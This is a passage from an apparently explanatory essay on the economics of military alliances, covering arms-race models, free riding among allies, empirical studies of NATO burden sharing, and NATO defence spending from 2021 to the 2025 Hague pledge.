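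Germany's military budget was slightly smaller in 1911 than in 1909, then rose by 40% in 1913 alone. Stevenson explains that the German navy had priority until the winter of 1911–12, when the government switched to the army, and that the First Balkan War then led to another army law in 1913. France responded to that law by lengthening military service from two years to three. Stevenson considers action and reaction the best explanation of the race on land, but says it can't explain how the race started. He attributes the start to Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan and to a series of diplomatic crises.

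Adding up budgets also requires deciding which countries belong to each bloc and whom their arms are meant to be used against. Richardson's total counts the battleships that Austria-Hungary was building against Italy, its own ally, as a threat to France and Russia. It leaves out Italy and Britain altogether. Britain wasn't formally bound to fight, but according to 1914-1918-online it spent £66 million on its army and navy in 1904, more than any other European power. Adding Britain to France and Russia, and Italy to Germany and Austria-Hungary, would have given totals of £157 million and £82 million for that year, making Richardson's assumption that the two sides were alike much harder to defend.

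Even with the right members and perfect figures, the pooled line couldn't show how much allies relied on each other. Its slope of 0.73 measures how far the bloc's response exceeds its drag. For two identical allies on each side, that is 2k − a(1 + w), and many combinations give the same number. Suppose the drag was 0.5 a year:

| Weight on allied arms, w | Response, k, that gives a slope of 0.73 |
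|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the allies trust each other completely but fear the enemy so much that even an arms race between two single nations would have grown without limit. In the last row, the response is just below the drag, so a race between two single nations would have levelled off.

Conybeare and Sandler found that these allies' forces were more often complements than substitutes, which favours a weight below 0. If the weight was as low as −0.5, no country was fearful enough to keep up a runaway race against a single rival, and it took the alliances to produce one.

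## When better cooperation inside an alliance provokes the rival

When allies count each other's arms in full towards their own defence, each spends less, which calms an arms race. But if the enemy's arms are fixed, this free riding leaves the allies with too little defence. The usual remedy is a treaty in which every member promises to spend more. Whether the treaty leaves them better off depends on how the enemy responds.

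### What a treaty buys once the enemy reacts

Suppose an alliance's security is its own arms minus θ times its rival's, where θ is the harm that each rival unit does. If the rival adds r units for every unit the alliance adds, one more unit changes the alliance's security by

1 − θr

When θr exceeds 1, arming makes the alliance less safe. If θ is 1, this happens when the rival more than matches every increase. In the earlier race between two pairs of allies, r was 1.2 for a bloc whose members ignored each other's arms and 0.6 for one whose members counted them in full, so provoking a distrustful bloc is more dangerous.

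A treaty may not be worth making even when θr is below 1, because arms cost money. Each ally deciding alone buys arms until the next unit of security is worth only what it costs. If all n allies then buy one more unit, each pays for one and gets n(1 − θr) units of security, so the treaty is worth making only if n(1 − θr) is above 1. That requires θr to be below 0.5 for two allies and below 0.8 for five.

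Bruce studied two allies and one adversary, and showed that cooperation between the allies can leave all three countries worse off. The formula from the earlier examples, with a weight of 0.9 on private goods and 0.1 on defence, gives the same result. Each side's security is 10 plus its own arms minus the other side's. The allies have incomes of 100 each and the adversary has 110.

| | Allies' total arms | Rival's arms | Allies' security | Each ally's private goods |
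|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies free ride | 20 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Treaty, if the rival did nothing | 29 | 20 | 19 | 85.5 |
| Treaty, after the rival's first reaction | 29 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 85.5 |
| Treaty, once both sides have settled | 67.4 | 62.6 | 14.7 | 66.3 |

The allies expect to give up 4.5 units of private goods each and gain 9 units of security. But the rival adds 0.9 units of arms for every unit they add, so they gain only 0.9 units of security. If the allies keep revising the treaty in response to the rival's latest level of arms, and the rival keeps reacting, they eventually spend more than three times as much as they did when free riding. By their own formula, the allies are worse off in the third row than in the first and much worse off in the last, as is the rival.

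The rival reacts strongly for the same reason that the allies free ride. Under this formula, a country cuts its arms by 0.9 units when an ally provides one more unit of security, and adds 0.9 units when a rival takes one away.

Coordination does harm here because the allies treat the rival's arms as fixed each time they revise the treaty. If they foresaw the reaction, they would use the treaty to agree on cuts instead. With these numbers, if the allies scrapped all their arms, the rival would cut its own from 20 to 2, and the allies would be better off than in any row of the table. The 10 units of security that everyone has without arms make this look safer than it would be. *Defense Expenditures and Allied Cooperation* (Ihori 2000) similarly found that a bloc that moves first can do better by cooperating. It also found that cooperation can help even when the rival reacts strongly, if each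 bloc has many members.

### How strongly rivals react

Collier and Hoeffler's *Military expenditure* estimated from global data for 1960–99 that when one country raises its military spending, its own spending and its neighbour's each eventually rise by more than twice the initial increase. For two identical neighbours, this implies an r of at least 0.78, meaning that each adds at least 0.78 units for every unit the other adds. If rival blocs responded at that rate and θ were 1, a treaty to spend more would hurt an alliance of four and slightly help an alliance of five. This is only a rough guide, because neighbours are not always rivals and a bloc may not react as a single country does.

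Rivals may also react differently. In a later paper with the same title as his first, Ihori (2018) used this to explain a Cold War puzzle. NATO's members worried a great deal about security, yet they left spending decisions to each government. The Warsaw Pact's members coordinated closely, even though he assumed they cared more about living standards.

In his model, the bloc that cares less about security reacts more strongly. With three members in each bloc and no cooperation, a bloc that puts a weight of 0.3 on security adds about 0.88 units for every unit its rival adds, whereas a bloc with a weight of 0.9 adds only 0.25. The bloc with the lower weight starts with more private goods, so it gives those up to replace the lost security. NATO would therefore have provoked a large reaction by cooperating, and the Warsaw Pact only a small one.

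The explanation depends on implausible numbers. In Ihori's calculations, with three members per bloc, cooperation benefits a bloc only if its rival puts a weight of more than about 0.5 on security. No NATO member spent close to half its income on defence. At realistic weights, neither bloc should have cooperated. Ihori also mentions a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union could direct its allies while the United States had to persuade democracies.

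### Free riding as unplanned restraint

Bruce also found that a treaty can help the alliance that signs it and still form part of a prisoner's dilemma for the whole world. A contest between two blocs of two countries each shows how. Winning is worth V to each member of the winning bloc, and a bloc's chance of winning is its share of the four countries' total spending.

A member deciding alone counts only its own gain from a better chance of winning. If both blocs free ride, each bloc spends 0.25V in total and has an even chance of winning, so its two members together net V − 0.25V, or 0.75V. A bloc that coordinates counts the gain to both members, so it spends more. The table gives each bloc's total net gain, listing the first bloc's before the second's.

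| | Second bloc free rides | Second bloc coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| **First bloc free rides** | 0.75V, 0.75V | 0.44V, 0.89V |
| **First bloc coordinates** | 0.89V, 0.44V | 0.5V, 0.5V |

If only the first bloc coordinates, it spends 0.44V against the other's 0.22V and wins two times in three. It nets 0.89V, so it gains by coordinating. It also gains if the other bloc is already coordinating, because it then nets 0.5V instead of 0.44V. But when both coordinate, each spends 0.5V, twice as much as when neither does, and the odds are even again.

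Free riding acts here as unplanned restraint. Each ally holds back on arms to save its own money, which benefits the other bloc. Larger blocs lose more of this restraint when they coordinate. With five members in each bloc, a bloc's net gain falls from 2.25V when the allies on both sides free ride to 1.25V when both sides coordinate.

In Bruce's example, the adversary arms almost as fast as the allies do, so a treaty hurts the allies straight away. In the contest, the bloc whose members still free ride cuts its spending slightly, from 0.25V to 0.22V, because it now has less chance of winning. The treaty backfires only when that bloc signs one too.

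Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, argued that this restraint can itself be a reason to form alliances. In her model, people fight over a resource, and the members of the winning alliance then fight each other over what they produce with it. If four people fight separately, they spend three quarters of the resource's value. If they form two pairs, they spend an eighth of it on the first fight, because each person can rely on a partner and will have to share any winnings. Each person's expected gain rises from about 6% of the resource's value to about 9%, even though the winning pair wastes half its output on the second fight. She found that this restraint alone can make alliances stable if enough people are involved.

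The same problem can arise outside military alliances. Hattori studied two groups that each provide a public good and choose whether to cooperate internally, and found that this choice can become a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how each group's good affects the other. Quérou (2026), in *Group-level cooperation*, analysed a more general case in which only one group cooperates. Under some conditions its members would do better to commit in advance to not cooperating, even at a cost, but under others their cooperation benefits both groups.

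### A rival that doesn't hold back

Free riding can restrain an arms race only if the rival arms less when the allies do. A government that will attack whenever it expects to win won't disarm just because its target has. In that case r is zero, the original argument for spending more applies in full, and the allies could lose a war because they spent too little.

Suppose an aggressor has 20 units of arms and needs 1.5 times the defenders' arms to win. The allies then need at least 13.3 units to be safe. Free riding would leave the two equal allies in the pure public-good example with only 10.5, and they would be attacked, though they would have been willing to pay for 20 between them. If the aggressor needed three times the defenders' arms, 6.7 units would be enough, and the allies would be safe despite free riding. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager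 and Dafoe, 2024) likewise finds that when defenders have a large advantage, states need few arms to deter attack.

Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, apply a similar test to whole networks of alliances. They call a country vulnerable if an aggressor and its allies outweigh the country and those of its own allies who haven't joined the attack. They prove that no network is stable without trade. Alliances are costly, so countries drop any that they don't need for defence. This is dangerous in the same way as economising on arms, because it leaves some country open to attack by a new coalition.

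Jackson and Nei's historical figures are hard to reconcile with the view that strong alliances mainly provoke rivals. Countries had about 2.5 alliances each on average between 1816 and 1950, and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The rate of war per pair of countries in 1960–2000 was less than a tenth of the rate in 1820–1959. Jackson and Nei attribute much of this change to trade, which gives countries reasons to keep their allies and not to attack their trading partners. Nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time, so the figures can't show how much of the decline in war was due to alliances alone.

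Some rivals may arm less against a stronger alliance, as DiGiuseppe and Shea's results for America's allies suggested. The hardest rival to deal with is one that matches every increase in spending but ignores every cut, because a treaty to spend more starts an arms race and one to spend less invites an attack.

### When allying lowers the chance of winning

An alliance can also fail to help its members in a fight. In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders describe a contest between three equal parties, where each party's chance of winning is again its share of the spending. If the prize is worth 1 and nobody allies, each party spends 0.22 and nets 0.11 on average. Any two parties have a combined two-in-three chance of winning.

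Now suppose two of them form an alliance and agree to split the prize equally. Each can rely on the other's spending and will get only half the prize, so together they spend 0.11 instead of 0.44. Their combined chance of winning falls to one in three. If they share the cost equally, each still nets 0.11, so they gain nothing from the alliance. The outsider's net gain rises from 0.11 to 0.44.

Boudreau and Sanders's solution to free riding is to divide the prize according to what each ally spent. An ally that spends more then gets more, so each fights as hard as it would alone, and their combined chance of winning returns to two in three. If fighting together also lowers their costs, they do better than they would without an alliance. But like a treaty, this rule raises the three parties' total spending, which doubles from 0.33 to 0.67 even without the lower costs.

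### Allies who might fight each other

*A rent‐seeking model of international competition and alliances* (Linster, 1993) showed that an alliance may become less effective as its members' interests converge. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler) examined the opposite case, in which allies suspect they may end up fighting each other. Arms bought against the common enemy are then also useful against the ally, so free riding becomes risky.

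The model has two allies and an outsider, each dividing its resources between arms and production. Suppose all three have equal resources. If the allies are certain to stay together, they spend a total of 20% of the three countries' combined resources on arms, the outsider spends 25%, and the allies win 44% of the time. If there is an even chance that the allies will fall out, their total rises to 31%, the outsider still spends 25%, and the chance that one or both allies will defeat the outsider is 56%.

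Niou and Zeigler conclude that some rivalry can make allies better off, and that countries may therefore seek out risky partners. In this example, rivalry helps the allies as long as the chance of a split is below one half. But at best, each ally's expected payoff rises by a little over 1%, while the outsider's falls by about a fifth, so the three countries together lose.

Rivalry between allies can also reverse the exploitation hypothesis. In another of their examples, one ally has 46% of the three countries' resources and the other has 29%. With an even chance that the alliance splits, the stronger ally spends 35% of its resources on arms and the weaker one 45%, because the weaker has more to fear from its partner. Niou and Zeigler suggest this could explain why the Baltic states raised their defence budgets as doubts grew about NATO's resolve. But the model is about the risk that allies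 might attack each other, while the Baltic states worry that their allies might not come to their defence.

Experiments give a less encouraging picture of rivalry between allies. In *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), allies fought an outside enemy and, if they won, sometimes fought each other over the winnings. Former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did, and expecting this reduced their joint effort against the enemy. An earlier version, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), reported that the prospect of a later fight did not discourage allies from spending, so the drop in effort may not be very robust. The 2010 version also reported much less free riding than the theory predicts.

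In Niou and Zeigler's model, the prospect of a fight between allies makes arms more valuable, because a country keeps the arms it built against the enemy and can use them if its ally turns on it. In the experiment, the allies fight each other after they win, which makes victory, and therefore the arms used to achieve it, less valuable. Which case applies to a real alliance depends on whether its members expect to fall out before victory or over the spoils afterward.

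### Eighty armed groups in the Congo

Most of these models have two or three sides, but real wars can be much more tangled. König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, modelled a war in which each group has its own list of allies and enemies. A group's strength is

own fighting + β × allies' fighting − γ × enemies' fighting

A group's share of the prize depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. Allies' effort adds to that strength and enemies' effort subtracts from it, so the group can fight less when its allies fight more but has to fight harder when its enemies do.

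König and colleagues estimated β and γ for the Second Congo War and its aftermath, using data on 80 armed groups from 1998 to 2010. They measured each group's effort by the number of clashes it took part in each year. The groups did not form two camps. Rwanda and Uganda, for example, entered the war on the same side but were fighting each other by 1999.

Simply comparing how much a group and its allies fight could mislead, because allies often fight more at the same time for shared reasons. König and colleagues therefore used rainfall to isolate the effect of an ally's fighting. Good rain makes farming pay better, so armed groups find it harder to recruit, and mud makes it harder for them to move. Rain in an ally's territory changes how much the ally fights without directly affecting the group itself, as long as the estimates account for rain in the group's own territory.

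In the preferred estimates, a group took part in 0.083 more clashes for every extra clash its enemies fought and 0.114 fewer for every extra clash its allies fought. Fighting by groups with no tie to it had almost no effect. A typical large rise in allies' fighting, of 86 clashes a year, would reduce a group's own total by about 10, which is more than the 6 clashes the average group fought in. Without the rainfall method, the allies' effect disappeared, so a comparison of raw figures would have missed the free riding.

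On these estimates, a group cuts its effort when an ally fights more by slightly more than it raises it when an enemy does, though the difference is within the margin of error. Free riding also held the violence down. As an illustration, for two pairs of allied groups that responded at these rates, fighting would be about 14% higher if partners stopped cutting their own effort when the other fought more. The model leaves out cases where allies' efforts are more effective together, which König and colleagues acknowledge can matter in real wars, and clashes between militias are a poor proxy for states' arsenals.

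König and colleagues also used the model to simulate ways of reducing the violence. Arms embargoes on particular groups generally did little, because other groups fought more. Ending the hostility between a pair of enemies worked better, and sometimes prevented far more fighting than the two had been doing against each other. Removing all foreign groups cut the violence by 27% if the remaining groups kept the same allies and enemies, and by 41% if they could change them.

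## What the evidence says about free riding

The Congo study could detect free riding because rain changed how much a group's allies fought. Defence budgets offer nothing as convenient, which is one reason studies of states disagree. Another is that people use "free riding" for claims that need separate tests:

- A country spends less when its allies spend more.
- Small allies do this more than large ones.
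- The members of an alliance spend less in total than they would without it.

One of these claims can be true without the others. In the pure public-good example, two allies that each have an income of 100 both cut their spending from 10 to 5.3. Each cuts because the other is armed, and their total spending falls by almost half, but neither exploits the other.

### Do allies cut back when others spend more?

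George and Sandler estimated how NATO members' spending from 1968 to 2015 responded to what the other members spent, and did the same for the years since 1991 and since 1999. They found widespread free riding in all three periods. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's estimates for NATO also suggest free riding, with an effect that is small at first and larger over 15 years.

Other studies find the opposite. *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures* (2011) reports that countries' military spending rises and falls with their allies' spending, especially within the same defensive alliance. Skogstad (2015), in *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era*, compared the military burdens of 124 countries from 1993 to 2008 and found that a country's burden tends to move with its neighbours'. But he chose his weights to reflect which countries might attack each other, so his result doesn't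 separate fear of rivals from any response to friends. His method also assumes that every country responds equally strongly.

A shared threat could produce these positive results even if every ally free rides. Suppose the enemy in the opening case becomes more dangerous, so that each ally would spend 120 alone instead of 90. Both then end up spending 80 instead of 60. Anyone who saw only the budgets would conclude that allies match each other's increases in full, although each still cuts its own spending by half of what the other spends. To detect the free riding, researchers have to measure the threat well enough to remove its effect.

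Results also depend on whether a study uses burdens or amounts of money. In 2020, according to NATO (2025), the combined burden of the European members and Canada rose from 1.51% to 1.69% of GDP, an increase of 12%. Their spending rose by less than 5% after inflation, and most of the rest came from the fall in GDP during the pandemic. The American burden rose that year too. A recession can push allies' burdens up together even when no government is reacting to another. Studies of burdens do tend to find positive responses, whereas George and Sandler used amounts.

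In *Free-riding in alliances*, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer studied how fast military budgets grew instead of how large they were, to avoid mistaking a large country's wider interests for free riding by its allies. For 12 of America's NATO allies from 1956 to 1988, they estimated how much the growth rate of each ally's military spending changed for every percentage point of growth in American spending. They did the same for Soviet spending in years when it grew faster than American spending.

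| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
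| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| United Kingdom | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Plümper and Neumayer reasoned that an ally does its part if it fully matches American increases, Soviet increases, or some mixture of the two. They called an ally a free rider if its responses to American and Soviet increases add up to less than 1. By this standard, every ally except Portugal was free riding, although West Germany met the standard when they left out the main years of the Vietnam War.

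Under this demanding standard, an ally that ignored both superpowers would score zero and count as a heavy free rider, even though it wasn't cutting its budget because of anyone else's. Only the first column bears on the narrower question of whether an ally spends less when the United States spends more. The Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey clearly did, while Canada and Portugal did the reverse. The other six allies' responses were small or too uncertain to judge. As Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge, growth rates also can't reveal free riding by an ally that started with a low budget and then kept pace.

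Part of the disagreement is only about words. Palmer found that when the American burden rose, America's allies raised theirs too, but by less. He took this as a sign of bargaining among allies, because countries that treated American arms as a pure substitute would have cut their own. Plümper and Neumayer call the same behaviour a mild form of free riding.

### Do small allies free ride more?

Olson and Zeckhauser's ranking of NATO's members in 1964 is the best-known support for the idea that small allies exploit large ones, but the pattern didn't last. Plümper and Neumayer cite work by Todd Sandler and John Forbes, who found a rank correlation between size and burden of 0.32 for 1960 and 0.10 for 1975. It stopped being statistically significant after 1967. (Olson and Zeckhauser's own figure for 1960 was twice as high, so the result depends heavily on the data and method.)

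Oneal studied the years from 1950 to 1984 and also found that the link between size and burden faded. He measured each economy by what its money could buy at home, and added 10% to the defence budgets of countries with conscription to allow for its hidden cost. In a later study covering 1950 to 1986, he and Paul Diehl also accounted for Soviet spending and members' recent military disputes. The estimated effect of size fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards, but remained statistically significant.

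None of this work can fully separate free riding from a large country's wider interests. Plümper and Neumayer's estimates suffer less from this problem and show no link between an ally's GDP and how much it free rode. The correlation was 0.10, or −0.12 without Portugal, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Britain, one of the largest economies of the twelve, had the lowest score.

Geography explained the scores better. Allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, free rode less. The correlation was −0.72 without Portugal, though that leaves only eleven countries. Pedersen and Ohrt similarly found no support for the claim that a member's GDP determined its burden in NATO from 2009 to 2019. Small allies still free rode, but less than the theory predicts, because some benefits of defence spending went only to the country that paid.

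These studies all cover one unusual alliance. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) tested the size prediction on 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. It compared changes in military spending among members with different shares of their alliance's GDP, and found little evidence that those with small shares free ride. Alley's research group, Statecraft Lab (2021), gives two possible reasons: alliance security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or allies may bargain over who pays.

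Alley's test is much broader than the others, which makes its results harder to interpret. A country often belongs to several alliances but has only one military budget, so it is hard to know which alliance prompted a change in spending. Olson and Zeckhauser used size to mean how much an ally valued the common defence, which a share of GDP doesn't quite measure.

NATO's recent figures are consistent with Alley's findings. Among the 29 NATO members that had armed forces in 2021, the rank correlation between GDP and burden was 0.05 that year and 0.08 in 2024. Part of the change since 1964 comes from new members in eastern Europe, which are mostly small and include some of the countries with the heaviest burdens. Among the fourteen countries Olson and Zeckhauser studied, the correlation in 2024 was still 0.25.

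### Do alliances lower total spending?

Whether an alliance saves its members money depends on what they would have spent without it. The Cato Institute calculates that since about 1960 the United States has accounted for an average of 36% of allied GDP and more than 61% of allied defence spending. This division is very uneven, but it doesn't show that the alliances lowered anyone's spending. They may have raised America's. If they did, total allied spending could have risen or fallen, even if the other allies saved money.

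Comparing allied countries with unallied ones doesn't solve the problem, because countries don't join alliances at random. Suppose a country in danger would spend 4% of its income on defence without an ally and 3% with one, while a safe country with no allies spends 2%. The alliance lowers the first country's spending by one percentage point, but comparing the two countries would suggest that it raises spending by the same amount.

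Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and its burden rose by 70% between 2021 and 2024, from 1.41% to 2.40%. That timing doesn't show that joining caused the increase. Spending had already grown by 21% after inflation in 2022, and both that growth and the decision to join followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February of that year.

The bias can also run the other way if safe countries are more likely to form pacts, which is the main objection to the finding that countries with democratic allies spend less. Biases in both directions could explain why the results conflict. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* describes studies in which alliances raise military spending, lower it or make no difference. The best-controlled estimates, by DiGiuseppe and Poast and by DiGiuseppe and Shea, suggest that a defence pact alone changes spending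 little, and that countries spend less when they have reason to trust the pact.

Even a real reduction in defence effort needn't be free riding. *Free riding network effects and burden sharing in defense cooperation networks* finds that countries make less defence effort when they belong to a tightly connected group that cooperates on defence. Free riding may be easier in such groups because members find it harder to punish one another. But members may also adopt similar policies and get the same defence for less money, so their budgets could fall without any free riding.

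### What budgets leave out

Most of these studies treat a country's defence budget as its contribution to the alliance. Oneal listed several objections. Some countries turn money into military strength more efficiently than others, the market often doesn't set the price of weapons, and some forces serve purely national purposes. NATO's members have generally agreed to count all their forces anyway, reasoning that military strength anywhere indirectly helps Europe. Oneal cites Klaus Knorr, who criticised the defence burden as a measure at length but still concluded that it was the "least unsatisfactory" one available.

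The war in Ukraine has added another gap. NATO's definition of defence spending excludes direct military aid to partner countries. If an ally gives Ukraine a tank, the gift doesn't count, though it may do more to weaken Russia than a tank stored at home. Buying a replacement does count.

Adjusting for inflation can distort the figures too. Norway's defence budget rose by 15% in kroner in 2022, yet NATO's tables show a real cut of 10%. The likely reason is that surging gas prices pushed up the price index for Norway's total output without making soldiers or ships much more expensive. A study of real growth rates would therefore record a cut in Norway's defence spending in the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

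### NATO since 2022

NATO's European members and Canada raised their defence spending from $372 billion in 2021 to a planned $634 billion in 2026, at 2021 prices and counting Finland and Sweden in both years. US spending rose from $824 billion to $850 billion. The United States has about half of the allies' combined GDP, and its share of their defence spending has fallen from almost 70% to 57%. Most of the imbalance that Olson and Zeckhauser set out to explain has therefore disappeared, at least between the United States and the other allies as a group.

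The raw spending totals could support almost any theory, depending on the years chosen. From 2021 to 2023, American spending fell by $51 billion after inflation while the other allies' spending rose by $46 billion, which looks like nearly perfect substitution. In 2024, American spending rose by $50 billion and the others' by $65 billion, which looks like matching.

The three main explanations for the increase are the threat from Russia, doubt about American protection and political pressure from Washington. The timing suggests that the threat from Russia started it. Counting Finland and Sweden throughout, spending by the European members and Canada grew by about 4% in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 16% in 2024. It grew by nearly 20% in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), and should grow by 11% in 2026, according to Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026).

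About two fifths of the total increase had therefore come by 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and the allies agreed on a higher spending target in June 2025. Governments may have spent more because they expected his return, though their spending grew by only 4% to 6% a year in his first term, when he also complained loudly about the allies' budgets.

Individual members' burdens are more informative. The 2026 figures come from Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) and ICDS, and the earlier figures come from NATO's 2025 tables.

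| Country | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 1.95% | 3.09% | 5.33% |
| Estonia | 2.02% | 3.37% | 5.11% |
| Latvia | 2.16% | 3.36% | 4.92% |
| Poland | 2.19% | 3.79% | 4.68% |
| Greece | 3.66% | 2.74% | 3.65% |
| United States | 3.48% | 3.21% | 3.17% |
| Germany | 1.43% | 2.00% | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 2.29% | 2.33% | 2.56% |
| France | 1.90% | 2.03% | 2.22% |
| Italy | 1.52% | 1.50% | 2.1% |
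| Portugal | 1.52% | 1.58% | 2.1% |
| Belgium | 1.04% | 1.29% | 2.0% |

By 2024, Poland and the Baltic states had each raised their military spending by more than a percentage point of GDP, while Italy, Portugal, France and Britain had barely moved. We would expect this if countries were reacting to Russia, since the danger is greatest on its borders. Italy, Portugal and Belgium made their big increases only after 2024, and then stopped at about 2%, NATO's target since 2014.

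That stopping point is the best evidence for political pressure. DW lists ten allies, from Canada to Albania, that reported burdens between 2.00% and 2.05% for 2025. Neither fear of Russia nor doubt about America would lead such different countries to want almost exactly the same burden. Three of the ten fell short of 2% in NATO's revised figures: Czechia (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%). The figures for 2026 are also plans, and may likewise be revised down.

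The effect of doubt about the United States is harder to isolate. In principle, doubt could explain the whole increase of $262 billion. If the threat hadn't changed, the other allies, taken together, would have had to lower the weight they put on American arms by about 0.3. But doubt about America and fear of Russia should raise spending in the same places, because whether help will come matters most to the countries likeliest to need it. E-International Relations' article argues that the two work together, and that allies who fear being abandoned spend more when they also face a serious threat. Lithuania and Estonia fit that description, but we can't tell from their spending alone how much each fear contributed. Their early increases suggest that fear of Russia came first, though doubt about America could explain much of the acceleration in 2025 and 2026.

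These figures are hard to reconcile with the pure public-good model. Lithuania accounted for about 0.2% of NATO's planned spending in 2025, so even a very large increase in its budget hardly changes the alliance's total. In that model, Lithuania would pay for more defence only if it valued another unit as highly as the whole United States did. The joint-products model fits the figures better, because Lithuanian troops defend Lithuania in particular. It also fits Greece, which has its own quarrel with Turkey and plans to spend almost the same share of GDP in 2026 as it did before the invasion.

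The pure model also predicts the American budget poorly. If the United States treated allied arms as a substitute for its own and cut its spending by half of what the others added, it would now be spending about $690 billion, but it plans to spend $850 billion. By 2026 it had not used its allies' build-up to save money overall, though it may yet cut its forces in Europe. The allies' extra forces may be of little use to the United States if it is arming mainly for a war with China.

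## How allies get each other to pay

An ally that buys a tank pays the whole price, but its partners get part of the benefit. Political pressure can still lead it to buy the tank, as seems to have happened in Italy, Portugal and Belgium after 2024. Olson and Zeckhauser preferred to have allies split the price of the next tank, which would leave governments free to follow their own interests.

### Sharing the cost of each added unit

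Under marginal cost sharing, each member pays a fixed percentage of every added unit of a common good. Suppose ten countries each have an income of 100 and the preferences of the pure public-good example. If they decide separately, each pays the full price of whatever it buys, and together they buy 11 units. If each instead pays 10% of every unit, each wants ten times as much as it would buy alone. All ten then favour a total of 100 units, the efficient amount, and each pays 10.

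Schelling (1955), in *International cost-sharing arrangements*, made a similar proposal for alliances. As Olson and Zeckhauser describe it, the members would fix each country's share of their total spending but not the total. A country with a 10% share would get the forces bought with its own money and those bought with the other 90%.

Each member's share of the cost has to match how much it values the next unit, or the members will disagree about the total. If two allies with incomes of 100 and 50 split the cost equally, the richer wants 20 units and the poorer wants 10. If they pay two thirds and one third, both want 15, which is the efficient amount. But the poorer ally now pays 5, and is worse off than when it was free riding and paid nothing.

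Chen and Zeckhauser advise allies to share out only the improvement, which solves this problem. The richer ally keeps paying for the 10 units it would have bought anyway, and the two split the cost of any further units, with the poorer paying 36%. Both still want a total of 15, and now both gain. The agreement ends the shortage, but the burden is still uneven, as the richer ally spends 13.2% of its income on defence and the poorer only 3.6%.

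Cost sharing also gives each country a reason to seek common funding for things it wants for itself. If it pays a tenth of shared costs, its allies pay the other nine tenths. Britain, for example, would gladly have put its Falklands garrison on a common account, but Norway would have objected. Cost sharing therefore works best for things whose purpose every member accepts.

### Who paid for NATO's pipelines

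NATO's members shared the cost of their common supply depots, pipelines and similar facilities in percentages that they had negotiated. Olson and Zeckhauser used this to test their theory, by comparing how the members divided infrastructure costs with how they divided ordinary military spending. Their figures for 1960 give these shares of the fourteen members' totals:

| Country | National income | Military budgets | Infrastructure costs |
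|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Larger members tended to bear a heavier burden for ordinary defence but a lighter one for infrastructure. The correlation between size and defence burden was +0.49 in 1964, while the rank correlation between a member's income and the percentage of it spent on infrastructure was −0.54.

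This contrast is the best evidence that the way allies pay affects who pays. But marginal cost sharing only removes the larger allies' reason to pay more than their share, and doesn't explain why smaller allies should pay more than theirs. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested several other reasons. The facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host country, and building them brought in foreign currency. A minor ally could also gain prestige for little money. These private benefits could account for much of the reversal. The test also covers only how the cost was divided, not whether sharing led NATO to build closer to the efficient number of pipelines.

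NATO still shares costs in this way, but only for a tiny part of its defence. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), its common funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, less than half a percent of what the allies spent on defence. The United States pays about 14.9% of these funds under a formula based on national income, although it accounts for well over half of allied defence spending. To extend the system to armies, each government would have to let its allies help decide how many soldiers it pays for.

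Olson and Zeckhauser also suggested that NATO's smaller members could form a union. In the worked example, two allies with incomes of 50 each pay nothing, while a third with an income of 100 spends 10. If the two smaller allies merged, their union and the larger ally would spend 5.3 each. Total defence would rise only from 10 to 10.5, so the union would mainly shift half the cost onto the smaller countries. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a union would be in America's interest, but on these numbers the smaller members would need some other reason to join.

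### Spending pledges

When allies pledge to spend more, each still pays the full price of the arms it buys. But the pledge may lead each ally to expect the others to do more, and may make it embarrassing to fall short.

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. NATO's leaders adopted it in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and added that a fifth of each defence budget should go on major equipment. CSIS counts three of 27 members that met the 2% guideline in 2014 and seven of 29 in 2022. The European members and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation over those eight years, and by another 54% in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fear therefore seems to have raised spending much faster than the pledge did.

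At The Hague in June 2025, the allies committed to spending 5% of GDP a year by 2035. The declaration, which NATO (2025) published, divides this into two parts:

- **Core defence:** at least 3.5% of GDP, under NATO's usual definition of defence spending.
- **Related spending:** up to 1.5% of GDP on purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, civil preparedness and the arms industry.

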